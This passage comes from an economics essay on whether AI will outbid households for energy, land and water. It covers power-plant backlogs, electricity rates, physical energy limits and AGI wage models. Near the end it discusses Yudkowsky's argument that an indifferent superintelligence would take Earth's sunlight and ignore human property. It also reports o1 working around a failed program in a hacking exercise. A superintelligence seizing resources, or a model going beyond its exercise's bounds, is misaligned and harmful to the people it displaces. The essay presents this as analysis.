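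Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100 chip-hours, so each chip used about 1,260 watts, including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips need around 2,000 watts.

| Use of energy | Average watts |
|---|---|
| Food for one adult | 100 |
| Producing and cooking that food in a rich country | about 1,000 |
| All energy use per person, Ethiopia | about 500 |
| All energy use per person, United States | about 9,000 |
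| One H100 chip, with cooling | about 1,260 |
| One newer AI chip, with cooling | about 2,000 |
| One large AI data center | 100,000,000 |

One new AI chip uses as much energy as 20 people get from food, but less than a quarter of what one American uses in total. A 100-megawatt data center uses as much energy as a million people get from food, or as much as about 11,000 Americans or 200,000 Ethiopians use in total. These comparisons understate the data center's energy use a little, because it runs on electricity, and a gas-fired plant loses half or more of its fuel's energy in generating it.

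AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The food people eat provides about 820 gigawatts. AI's energy use could grow tenfold and still be lower than that, but it would put a heavy load on the grids supplying it.

### Comparing people with AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared the energy used by AI and by people when an interviewer in New Delhi asked him about AI's electricity use in February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He counted 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, plus the evolution of everyone who came before. He argued that a fairer test would compare the energy a person uses to answer a question with the energy a trained AI uses, and he thought AI had probably already caught up by that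 measure.

The food one person eats from birth to age 20 contains about 17,500 kilowatt-hours of energy. Training Grok 4 took as much energy as is in the food nearly 18,000 people eat by that age. It took as much as 200 Americans use for all purposes, including food, in their first 20 years. Epoch AI notes that AI companies also use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on the final training run. But a company can copy a trained model onto any number of chips, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

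Altman's claim about answering questions has some support. *More than MACs* (2025) divided the power the brain uses by the speed at which people talk and got about 6 joules per word. It found that language models running on H100 or newer B100 chips used less per word. In June 2025, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a human body uses in about 12 seconds. Long tasks take far more energy, but the work can still be valuable. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) tested five models on professional tasks and measured the dollar value of their work per unit of energy. GLM 5.2 added the most value, about $72 per task after costs, using roughly as much energy as a laptop uses in four hours.

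Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, objected that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. The technology site Futurism called Altman's remarks tone-deaf and complained that AI leaders often sound as if they despise the human race.

The comparison also has a practical flaw, because AI's energy use is added to the person's. If a company uses AI to write a report, the person who would have written it still has to eat. Using AI saves energy only if the person stops using some, for example by no longer driving to an office. Altman was defending AI's energy use, not proposing to take energy from people. But a buyer who cared only about output per unit of energy would count every meal as energy use, and the figures above suggest that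 such a buyer would often prefer the machine.

### A hectare of wheat or a hectare of solar panels

Electricity and food compete most directly for land, since a field can grow wheat or hold solar panels. American wheat farmers harvested a record 53.3 bushels per acre in 2025, according to Texas A&M's *Wheat Outlook* (2025). That is about 3.6 metric tons per hectare (2.5 acres). The wheat from one hectare contains roughly 14,000 kilowatt-hours of food energy, enough to feed 16 people for a year if they ate nothing else.

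A hectare of solar panels produces about 70 times as much energy as a hectare of wheat. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, traced the outlines of 736 American solar plants on satellite images and compared their areas with their output. The typical plant with sun-tracking panels produced 970,000 kilowatt-hours per hectare a year. Spread evenly over day and night, that would run about 55 of the newer AI chips. Wheat yields much less energy because it stores only about a thousandth of the year's sunlight as grain. A modern panel converts around a fifth of the light that hits it, but the rows cover only a quarter to two-fifths of the ground.

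The gap in revenue is about as large. At the 2025 price of $5 a bushel, the wheat on a hectare sold for about $660. Solar electricity from the same area would bring in about $39,000 at an assumed wholesale price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center could turn that electricity into more than $1 million of revenue at the rate in Microsoft's contract with IREN, though most of the money would go toward chips and buildings. Even a much higher wheat price would barely change the comparison. USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026) forecasts $6.30 a bushel for the 2026 harvest, the smallest American wheat crop since 1970. At that price, the 2025 yield would bring in about $830 per hectare.

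Installing solar panels costs far more than sowing wheat, so higher revenue alone doesn't guarantee that a solar company can outbid a farmer for the land. But if the company could spend 5% of its revenue on rent, it could offer about $1,900 a hectare, nearly three times what the wheat grown on that hectare sold for.

### Why panels have not displaced farming

The main reason panels have not pushed out farming is that they need so little land. If solar power supplied all 649 terawatt-hours that American data centers may use in 2030, the panels would cover about 670,000 hectares. Solar companies also lease land they can't build on. At one Nevada plant that Bolinger and Bolinger examined, the panels covered only 69% of the site, and at that ratio the sites would total about 970,000 hectares. American farmers harvest 36 million hectares of corn for grain, so the solar sites would equal less than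 3% of that area. Panels over all of the corn land would produce about 35,000 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than the world uses today.

Most of the sites don't have to be on good farmland. Solar panels need sunshine, fairly level ground and a nearby power line, but not fertile soil or rain. Some farmers can also grow crops or graze animals between the rows of panels. Gas and nuclear plants, which AI buyers can use instead, need far less land than solar.

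Computers can also go where people can't easily live, such as deserts or platforms at sea, and it would take a huge number of data centers to fill those places. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon take the land people live on, but only if unused land stays cheap to reach. A desert site may need a long new power line, while a farm beside an existing one may not, and AI buyers will choose whichever costs less. Bolinger and Bolinger expect land to get more expensive as solar spreads, even as panels get cheaper.

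Local zoning rules can keep solar panels off farmland no matter how much a solar company offers for the land. Green Building Advisor reports that these rules also leave fewer places for new power plants. A county that protects its farmland may therefore raise its residents' electricity prices.

### What can change over time

An AI company can't quickly turn more electricity into more AI, because it needs extra chips to use the extra power. For now, the number of installed chips therefore limits how much energy AI can take from people. When a data center switches off, though, its neighbors can use the power immediately.

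The limit on how much power AI can use rises as companies build more data centers. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The group expects the largest single training runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

In his exchange with Noah Smith, Newman accepted that energy and computing are not fungible in the short term, but argued that almost everything else can change use eventually. A farm robot could clear land for a chip factory. Materials for repairing houses could go into more robots, and the electricity that lights homes could power the construction. Investors can shift production from bread to chips by paying for the next chip factory instead of the next bakery, so existing goods don't have to be converted.

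Smith doubts that energy will be what limits AI because of Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He added in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that whatever makes chips so expensive can't move back and forth between chipmaking and households. Newman replied that the world could still build more factories, or keep building the older kind, and Smith agreed. Rising costs may therefore slow the growth of computing without stopping it. Some of what chipmakers need is highly specialized, but the engineers, steel and money behind it could have gone to other work.

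Copper goes into house wiring, power lines and motors as well as data centers, and a producer can sell it for any of these uses. Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, are less interchangeable because a neighborhood uses small ones and a data center uses large ones. But manufacturers need copper, special steel and skilled workers for both, and they can shift production toward the customers who pay more. This shift can delay a new housing development even when there is plenty of electricity to serve it.

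Water is interchangeable mostly within a single river basin or aquifer, because it is heavy and cheap and rarely worth moving far. Data centers use it for cooling, and 56% of them evaporate at least some of it, according to a report by the water company Xylem and Global Water Intelligence that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Others circulate the same water in a closed loop. OpenAI's complex in Abilene, Texas, needs 8 million gallons from the city to fill its system initially. Closed loops save water but often use more electricity, so they can shift competition from water to electricity.

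Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 750 million liters of water. That would cover 150 hectares of farmland half a meter deep, roughly what a water-intensive crop needs in a season. This is a small amount for a large farming region, but a dry town that shares an aquifer with a data center could struggle to spare it.

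## Can energy supply grow fast enough to serve both?

In the made-up town, households could still get by if new plants could supply as much energy as buyers wanted at $12 a unit, even though the AI buyer would have paid $25. No seller can charge $25 for long if a competitor can build a plant and sell at $12. AI buyers can therefore price people out only while supply lags behind demand, and how long that lasts depends on how fast companies can build plants.

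Supply elasticity is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by one percent. It is usually low at first and higher later. A power company can add little supply in time for a cold snap next week, but it can build several plants in ten years.

### What delays new power plants

Many of the power plants that AI companies want soonest would burn gas in turbines, which work much like jet engines and drive generators. According to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, customers worldwide had 110 GW of turbines on order at the end of 2025, factories could make 60 to 70 GW a year, and the wait was six years. Small turbines arrive sooner, in 18 to 36 months, according to Utility Dive.

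The backlog of gas turbine orders kept growing in 2026. In the second quarter, the American manufacturer GE Vernova (2026) signed orders and reservations for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), the company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. Only about a fifth of its customers are data center operators, and they wait in the same line as utilities that need plants for growing suburbs. Penrod (2026) reported in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* that executives at GE Vernova's German rival, Siemens Energy, think demand could stay high until 2035.

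Turbine manufacturers are expanding slowly because they lack skilled workers and few factories can make the blades for the hottest part of a turbine, each grown from a single crystal of metal, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). GE Vernova planned to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). It expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. If that price rise were the only reason for the expansion, the supply elasticity would be about 0.4 over two years and 1 over four. High prices also attract competitors. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, according to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

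New plants also need transformers to raise their output to grid voltage. American demand for these transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and buyers of the largest units wait up to four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). The smaller transformers that serve neighborhoods are easier to get. Wood Mackenzie estimated a 10% shortfall of those in 2025, compared with 30% for large ones, according to POWER Magazine. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer production capacity by half by 2030, according to Penrod's *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026).

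A finished power plant is of little use to the public until it has permits and a grid connection. Projects wait in a queue while grid operators study whether their lines can carry the extra power. The physicist Amory Lovins (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that in May 2025 the American queue held more solar, wind and storage capacity than the country's entire existing generating capacity, and complained that new federal rules were stalling these projects. Large customers have to queue too. By February 2025 the Texas grid operator had requests from new users for 99 GW, more than the grid had ever supplied at once. Engineers have to study all of these projects, including the many that will never be built.

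### What new power costs once someone builds it

Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. The increase adds less than a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour if the plant runs 60% of the time for 20 years and its investors earn 10% a year.

The turbine is 20% to 30% of the cost of an efficient gas plant, so the whole plant would cost $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt. On the same assumptions, that comes to 4.5 to 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fuel might add 3 cents, for a total of roughly 8 to 10 cents before the cost of wires. That is about twice the wholesale price assumed earlier for solar power, which would matter to a poor family, but it is only about 2% of the $4.76 that a B200 chip earns per kilowatt-hour. As long as companies can keep building gas plants at this cost and gas stays affordable, the price of electricity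 should not stay for long at the several dollars that AI buyers can pay.

The greater danger to households is therefore the delay before new supply arrives. During a six-year delay, the price of energy can rise far above the cost of new supply because no one can deliver any yet.

### Faster ways to add power

Solar panels don't need turbines, and crews can install them quickly. Solar, wind and storage made up 93% of the generating capacity that Lovins expected the United States to add in 2025. But solar output is harder to match to a data center that runs all night. At the typical American yield, a data center drawing a steady 100 MW would need about 900 hectares of panels, plus about 1,400 MWh of batteries to cover 14 hours of weak light or darkness. Those batteries would be empty by the second day of a storm. Lovins suggests putting new data centers and clean energy next to gas plants that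 seldom run. These plants already have turbines and grid connections, and could make up the shortfall in bad weather.

Other companies buy whatever generators they can find. Some Texas data centers run on modified jet engines of 48 MW each, according to EIA's *Air power* (2026). The manufacturer PROENERGY has agreed to supply the data center developer Crusoe with 13 similar machines by the summer of 2027, years before a large new turbine would arrive. The trade in secondhand turbines is also busy. Two sold recently for $12.5 million, while comparable new ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive, according to a Chinese news site, 凤凰网, in *AI数据中心缺电 二手燃气轮机市场火热* (2026).

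On-site generators let a data center run without waiting for a grid connection, and they leave existing power plants free to serve everyone else. But small units usually burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than large grid plants, as TechSpot points out, so they increase competition for gas.

The grid needs less new equipment to serve data centers that can switch off when demand peaks, because power companies build for those few hours a year. Suppose a grid can supply 150 GW, and its customers use more than 140 GW for only 40 hours a year. It could serve another 10 GW of data centers without a new plant if they agreed to switch off for those hours. The owner of a B200 chip would lose about $380 in rent a year, less than half a percent of what the chip earns. If the agreement got the data center connected a year sooner, the owner would gain around $83,000 in rent per chip. A company training a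 new model might accept these terms because its work can pause, but a hospital using AI to read scans could not.

### When a data center lowers its neighbors' bills

A new data center can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of what customers pay covers poles, wires and other fixed costs, and a large new customer spreads those costs over more kilowatt-hours. But a data center can also raise prices if it uses up the cheap supply. The grid operator then has to call on more expensive plants, and in a wholesale market the higher price applies to everybody's electricity.

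A hypothetical utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, has fixed costs of $600 million and buys power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of annual demand. All customers pay the same rate.

| What happens | Fixed costs per kWh | Power per kWh | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 6.0¢ | 6.0¢ | 12.0¢ |
| Data center uses spare capacity | 5.0¢ | 6.0¢ | 11.0¢ |
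| Power becomes scarce | 5.0¢ | 8.0¢ | 13.0¢ |
| Power stays cheap, but new lines cost $240 million a year | 7.0¢ | 6.0¢ | 13.0¢ |
| Utility builds those lines, then the data center closes | 8.4¢ | 6.0¢ | 14.4¢ |

The data center lowers the rate if it raises the price of power by less than 1 cent, or if the new lines cost less than $120 million a year. The lines would then cost less per kilowatt-hour of new sales than the 6 cents that existing customers already pay for fixed costs. If the data center paid for its own lines, its neighbors would pay 11 cents.

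Sharing fixed costs can save customers at most the 6 cents they were paying for those costs, but a severe shortage can multiply the price of power unless regulators cap it.

Households gain where the grid has spare capacity and the data center stays long enough to pay its share, but lose where the grid is already full and new equipment takes years to arrive. The United States seems to have moved from the first situation toward the second. EPRI researchers found that data center growth was associated with lower electricity rates between 2019 and 2024, but grids had excess capacity at that time. Since then, many regions have had to look for new supply, according to Latitude Media. Robin Millican, who co-wrote a Google-supported report from Columbia University, said in a LinkedIn post quoted by Latitude Media that the benefit depends on available supply, how regulators divide the costs and how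 utilities design their rates.

### Projections to 2050

Turbine factories can catch up in ten years, provided demand doesn't keep running ahead of them. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, tried to find out whether it would. They added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, which researchers use to project energy use, land use and emissions together, and ran it for the United States. Electricity use is

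E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

where S is the number of calculations AI performs in year t and γ is the electricity each one takes, including cooling. If AI performs ten times as many calculations and each takes a tenth of the electricity, the total stays the same.

Kim and colleagues assume in their baseline that computing performance per unit of energy never improves. AI data centers then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of all American electricity. If performance per unit of energy instead doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity use falls so low that they call the result implausible. How long efficiency keeps improving matters as much as how fast, because once it stops improving, growing demand eventually outweighs the gains.

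Kim and colleagues also varied how strongly people's use of AI responds to income and price. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income increases AI use by 2.5%. Raising that figure to 3.5% increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%, to around 2,100 TWh. Even large changes in the response to price moved electricity use by no more than 5%. This fits the earlier finding that expensive power barely deters AI buyers, but it is weak evidence, because the price of AI services must have changed little in these runs. A price change of just 10% would have been enough to move electricity use by about 5%.

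A tenth of the country's electricity would be a heavy load but would not threaten anyone's survival. However, the baseline treats AI as one more growing industry, so it is probably a poor guide to the scenario that Noah Smith and Pueyo worry about. If incomes grow 2% a year, the baseline has AI use growing about 5% a year, while the energy consumption of AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. Income growth is also an input to the model, so AI cannot speed up the economy and thereby increase demand for itself.

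### Are the forecasts inflated?

Lovins has spent decades arguing that forecasters overestimate the need for power plants, and he thinks they are doing it again. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Companies built hundreds of power plants that no one needed, and investors lost money.

He sees several reasons for the same mistake now. Forecasters extrapolate from a few places where data centers cluster, such as northern Virginia, where developers had signed contracts for about eight times the electricity that data centers there were using. Thirty-six states subsidize data centers, and utilities earn more by building for them. By his estimate, the technical efficiency of AI also roughly quadruples each year. National figures showed little sign of a surge when he wrote. American electricity use fell in 2023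 and rose 2% in 2024, while data centers' share of it rose from 4.4% to 4.5%.

Events since then have weakened the case. AI's energy use kept rising in 2025 even though, by the IEA's estimate, the energy needed for a given task was falling faster than Lovins assumed. Developers have also committed money to their plans by ordering turbines and paying high rents for chips. The comparison with 1999 is also loose, since the highest estimates for 2030 mentioned earlier are around 17% of American electricity, well below the half forecast in 1999.

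The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Lovins found it plausible that data centers would account for about a quarter of the growth in American electricity use through 2030, while the projection by Sarah Smith and colleagues implies about a third. Lovins was disputing forecasts that put the share at half to three-quarters.

His warning about a bubble has held up better. Unsold servers and falling chip rents in late November 2026 fit that warning, though they could also be a pause. Wood Mackenzie expects turbine orders to peak in 2026. If he is right, energy supply will not be short enough for AI buyers to take households' share. Households could still lose money by paying for power lines and plants that served a customer who left, as in the last row of the table above.

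### Sunlight and waste heat

People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere, 8,700 times as much. If energy use grows at a steady rate, the time until it hits a limit is

years = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 2% a year is close to what the world is used to. Growth of 10% would be extraordinary, but some people expect advanced AI to make it possible.

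| Limit | Power | Years at 2% | Years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth as much as today's greenhouse gases | 1,500 TW | 218 | 45 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 5,000 TW | 279 | 58 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 458 | 95 |
| The Sun's entire output | 383 trillion TW | 1,544 | 321 |

Waste heat is the first limit because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today it adds about 0.04 watts per square meter of Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases and other pollution that people have released add around 3. If energy use rose to 75 times today's level, waste heat would add as much as that pollution does now and eventually warm the planet by something like another 2°C. This limit applies to nuclear power, fusion and fossil fuels. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway,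 but they are limited by land, because people would go hungry long before panels covered every field.

None of these limits matters if energy demand levels off. An economy that settled at ten times today's energy use would stay far below all of them. If demand keeps growing, any finite supply eventually runs out, and doubling the supply delays that by only 35 years at 2% annual growth, or 7 years at 10%. Demand could level off because people run out of things they want computed, or because chips keep getting more efficient. An economy could also produce more value each year from the same energy.

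Energy could also be scarce long before supply reaches its physical limit. Suppose AI uses 30 GW now and its consumption keeps growing by 50% a year. In 16 years it would match all present human energy use, which is about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth. In the last of those years, AI companies would have to add nearly 7 TW, about a hundred times the turbine capacity the world's factories can make in a year today. Limited factory capacity would probably stop that growth long before physical limits did. Until then, AI buyers and households would compete for whatever the factories could deliver.

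### Power from space

Collecting sunlight in orbit is one way around the limits on land and heat. A solar panel there can stay in sunlight almost all the time and collect five or six times as much energy per year as it would at a good site on the ground.

The obstacle to running AI on solar power in orbit is the cost of launch. If the panels and the radiators that shed heat weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, and launching a kilogram cost $1,500, launching them would cost $15,000 per kilowatt. That is five to seven times the cost per kilowatt of building a gas plant. But it is less than a third of the $50,000 per kilowatt that Jensen Huang's estimate implies for AI infrastructure, so a company that could not get power on Earth might pay it. The computers would add weight, and repairs would be difficult.

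Computers in orbit would run on energy that no household could have used, and their heat would escape into space. The second condition, that AI and people need the same resources, would then no longer hold, at least for electricity. Beaming the power down to Earth would supply households too, but it would add waste heat to the planet.

### Yudkowsky and "the Sun is big"

Some people think AI will never seriously compete with humans for energy because space holds so much of it. Effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, often say that superintelligent AI would have the whole solar system and would leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, replied with some arithmetic in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods.

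He imagines a superintelligence enclosing the Sun in a Dyson shell, a structure that would capture all its light. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so the superintelligence would have to give up that fraction of its energy to leave a hole for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault would hardly miss that amount, but that doesn't mean he would give it to a stranger. Likewise, a superintelligence that doesn't care about people has no reason to accept even a tiny loss for them.

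Yudkowsky compares people paying a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, the trade would benefit a superintelligence only if it got more from what people made with the sunlight than from using the sunlight itself, and it would be odd if people were the better producers. Under the theory of comparative advantage, a weaker producer can still gain from trade, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the producer will earn enough to live on.

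The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would want all the sunlight rather than be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is that if a company built an AI that only went off to the woods with a solar panel, the company would count it as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He adds that training an AI on hard problems teaches it to be persistent. In a hacking exercise where the target program had failed to start, OpenAI's o1 model found a way to start it and make it output the answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, since a very determined problem solver can still stop when it has solved the problem.

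Critics can also question whether a superintelligence would be completely indifferent to people. Slight concern might be enough, and here the size of the Sun does matter. Suppose it devoted a billionth of its energy to people. If it had only the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would get 174 MW, equal to the energy 1.7 million people get from food. If it had the Sun's whole output, they would get more than twice the sunlight Earth receives now.

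Yudkowsky answers that an AI would have to care about people in particular. If Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money after about two billion of them and would probably never reach yours. But AI companies train their systems on human writing and reward them for helping people, so the systems are more likely to care about people than about something random. It is an open question whether such concern would survive in a far more capable system, and whether people would like the form it took.

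Even if a superintelligence keeps some concern for people, the optimists' argument is weaker for the period before it expands into space. Once it controls the Sun, it would give up very little by sparing Earth. Until then, Earth's land and energy are nearly everything it has, so leaving them to people would mean giving up a large share of its resources, and a slight concern might not be enough.

Human ownership of the shell would change the argument more than kindness would. Owners who lived on Earth would leave the hole for their own sake, and their neighbors would get sunlight too, because it can't be cut off house by house as electricity can. Owners who had moved elsewhere would have less reason to leave the hole. If everyone on Earth had an enforceable right to sunlight, a superintelligence that respected property would have to buy it from them, and they could refuse to sell.

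By that point in Yudkowsky's story, markets no longer protect anyone. He compares the situation to Europeans arriving in the Americas, who could gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived on it. A superintelligence that could enclose the Sun could presumably ignore human property law, so it would not need to outbid anyone. Even if it obeyed the law, the sunlight on its way to Earth might belong to no one. People would then lose that sunlight without a sale or a price they could try to match, as they lose the oxygen in Critch's production web.

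## Would people earn enough to keep buying?

A household can still afford energy if its income rises as fast as the price. When energy in the made-up town goes from $10 to $25 a unit, a family whose pay also grows to two and a half times its old level can buy as much energy as before. Most people live mainly on wages, so the fourth condition depends first on what employers would still pay for human work once AI could do it.

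### Why a worse doctor could keep her job

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* illustrates with the example of a doctor. Suppose an hour's appointment is worth $1,000 to the patient with an AI and $200 with a human doctor. The compute needed for the AI appointment could instead do $2,000 of electrical engineering, which is the opportunity cost of using it for medicine. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at something she does less well. She therefore keeps her job, even though the AI is five times better at it.

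Noah Smith thinks jobs like hers could pay very well, because people in a society made rich by AI might readily spend $2,000 on an appointment. He also rejects the common reply that AI will become too cheap for any of this to matter. He argues that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more done, so using AI for the least valuable jobs always means giving up a more valuable use of it.

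The argument depends on a shortage of something that AI needs and people don't. The doctor has work because there isn't enough compute for both medicine and engineering, and her own brain uses none. Suppose instead that chips are plentiful but energy is scarce, and that the energy needed to feed, house and warm the doctor for each hour she works could power another hour of AI engineering. An AI buyer could offer up to $2,000 for that energy, minus the cost of the chips. Medicine would still be the doctor's comparative advantage, but if the chips were nearly free, her $200 would buy only a tenth of the energy she needs.

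If the chips instead cost $1,900 for each hour of engineering, the AI buyer could offer at most $100 for the energy, and the doctor could pay more. This is why Smith relies on Rock's Law. If chip factories keep getting more expensive, companies will stop adding chips before they have bid energy prices above what people can afford. Electricity is a small share of data center costs today, which fits his argument.

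### Does investment remove the limit?

Newman's point that investors can move land, energy and materials into chipmaking applies to the doctor too. An investor would compare her $200 an hour with the value of all the AI work another chip factory would make possible. The limit on compute that protects her job would then last only until someone paid to build more chip factories.

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* traces this kind of disagreement to two rules that economists trust. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any work people do.) One rule is that labor keeps its value as the number of workers grows, because they find new things to do, and the other is that manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. AGI would be both labor and a manufactured good, so the two rules lead to opposite conclusions about its price. The price at any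 time would depend on whether businesses found new work for AI faster than factories could make chips. By the essay's guess, the compute and electricity for a human-level AI would probably cost well under 10 cents an hour. In that case, few employers would pay a person more than 10 cents an hour for work the AI could do equally well.

By the end of their exchange, Smith and Newman agreed on four points.

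1. If nature or technology limits how many resources can usefully go into AI, comparative advantage applies and people should have plenty of work.
2. An artificial limit, such as a cap on the energy that data centers use, would have the same effect.
3. If people share the wealth, for example through public ownership of natural resources, they may not find conventional jobs but won't need them.
4. If none of these things happens, some people, and perhaps a great many, will fall into poverty.

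Smith also set the condition that AI must replace all human skills, so people with skills AI lacked would stay valuable without any of these protections. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit in practice, and without one people would depend on caps or shared wealth. He had already complained in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that once energy is scarce, Smith's case relies on the hope that politicians will step in, rather than on economics.

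The same post described a problem that can arise even when energy is plentiful. Textbook examples usually treat the worker's time as the only thing a job uses up, but most jobs also use valuable materials and equipment. If a human surgeon loses more patients than an AI surgeon, hiring her is a bad choice even if she works for free. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gave an everyday example. You are about to cook dinner with $77 of ingredients, and a toddler offers to do it for you. The toddler's time is worth almost nothing, but you would probably decline because you would lose the ingredients.

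The first of the four points is also less reassuring than it seems. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines only who should do which job. Anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage.

### Barnett's model of falling wages

Matthew Barnett made this objection precise in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He starts with a standard formula for what an economy produces:

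output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. W is resources that investment cannot increase. Barnett's example is land, and he expects energy to act the same way in the long run. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling L, K and W together doubles output. AGI counts as labor because, by assumption, it can do anything a worker can do.

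In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Taking the derivative with respect to L gives

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c = a × output ÷ L

By the same reasoning, the price of a unit of land or energy is c × output ÷ W. Dividing the wage by that price shows how much land or energy a worker's pay can buy:

wage ÷ price of W = (a ÷ c) × (W ÷ L)

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If labor and capital both grow tenfold while W stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 10^0.9, or about 7.9. Ten times as many workers divide labor's share of that output, so each wage falls to 79% of what it was. The table compares this case with others, showing each figure as a multiple of its starting value.

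| What changes | Output | Wage | Price of land and energy | Land and energy a wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor grows tenfold | 4.0 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Labor and capital grow tenfold | 7.9 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Labor and capital grow tenfold, technology doubles | 15.9 | 1.59 | 15.9 | 0.1 |
| Labor, capital, land and energy all grow tenfold | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters most to someone competing with AI buyers for energy. Measured in goods overall, an improvement in technology of only 26% would cancel the fall in the wage from 1 to 0.79. But better technology doesn't change how much energy a wage buys, because in this model it raises the price of energy as much as it raises pay. In each of the first three rows, a worker who used to spend a tenth of her pay on energy would need all of it to buy the same amount.

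That result comes partly from the formula, in which the owners of land and energy always receive the same share of income. If producers found it harder to do without energy, its price would rise further. If new inventions let people live comfortably on less energy, they would need to buy less of it. The result also depends heavily on W being fixed. In the last row, where the energy supply grows as fast as the AI workforce, wages buy as much as before.

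Barnett does not expect wages to fall steadily. AI workers may multiply faster than the equipment they need, which would push wages down. The world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job. But AGI could also speed up invention enough to raise wages, perhaps for many years. He is more pessimistic about the distant future because technology must eventually stop improving. Productivity growth of even 1% a year, continued for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, wages depend only on the scarcity of land and energy.

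In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died, labor became scarce and pay recovered. AGI would remove that floor, because AI workers could keep the labor supply high even after people could no longer live on their pay. Wages could then fall until they only just covered the energy the AI workers use.

Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. People could still live on investments, welfare or charity, so he is not predicting starvation, and he describes himself as broadly optimistic about human welfare.

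The energy supply is not really fixed over 20 years, because companies can build many power plants in that time. His shorter-term guess therefore seems to depend mostly on factories and other equipment failing to keep up with AI workers, as in the first row of the table. Competition for land and energy matters more to his guess for the century.

### Restrepo and the cost of replacing a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more optimistic result about wages. He, too, assumes that AGI can do all human work if it has enough compute. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which might include live performance or hospitality. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people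 may do some of it too.

A person who does an hour of that work saves the compute that would otherwise have done it. In a competitive market, pay therefore settles at

wage = value of one unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker

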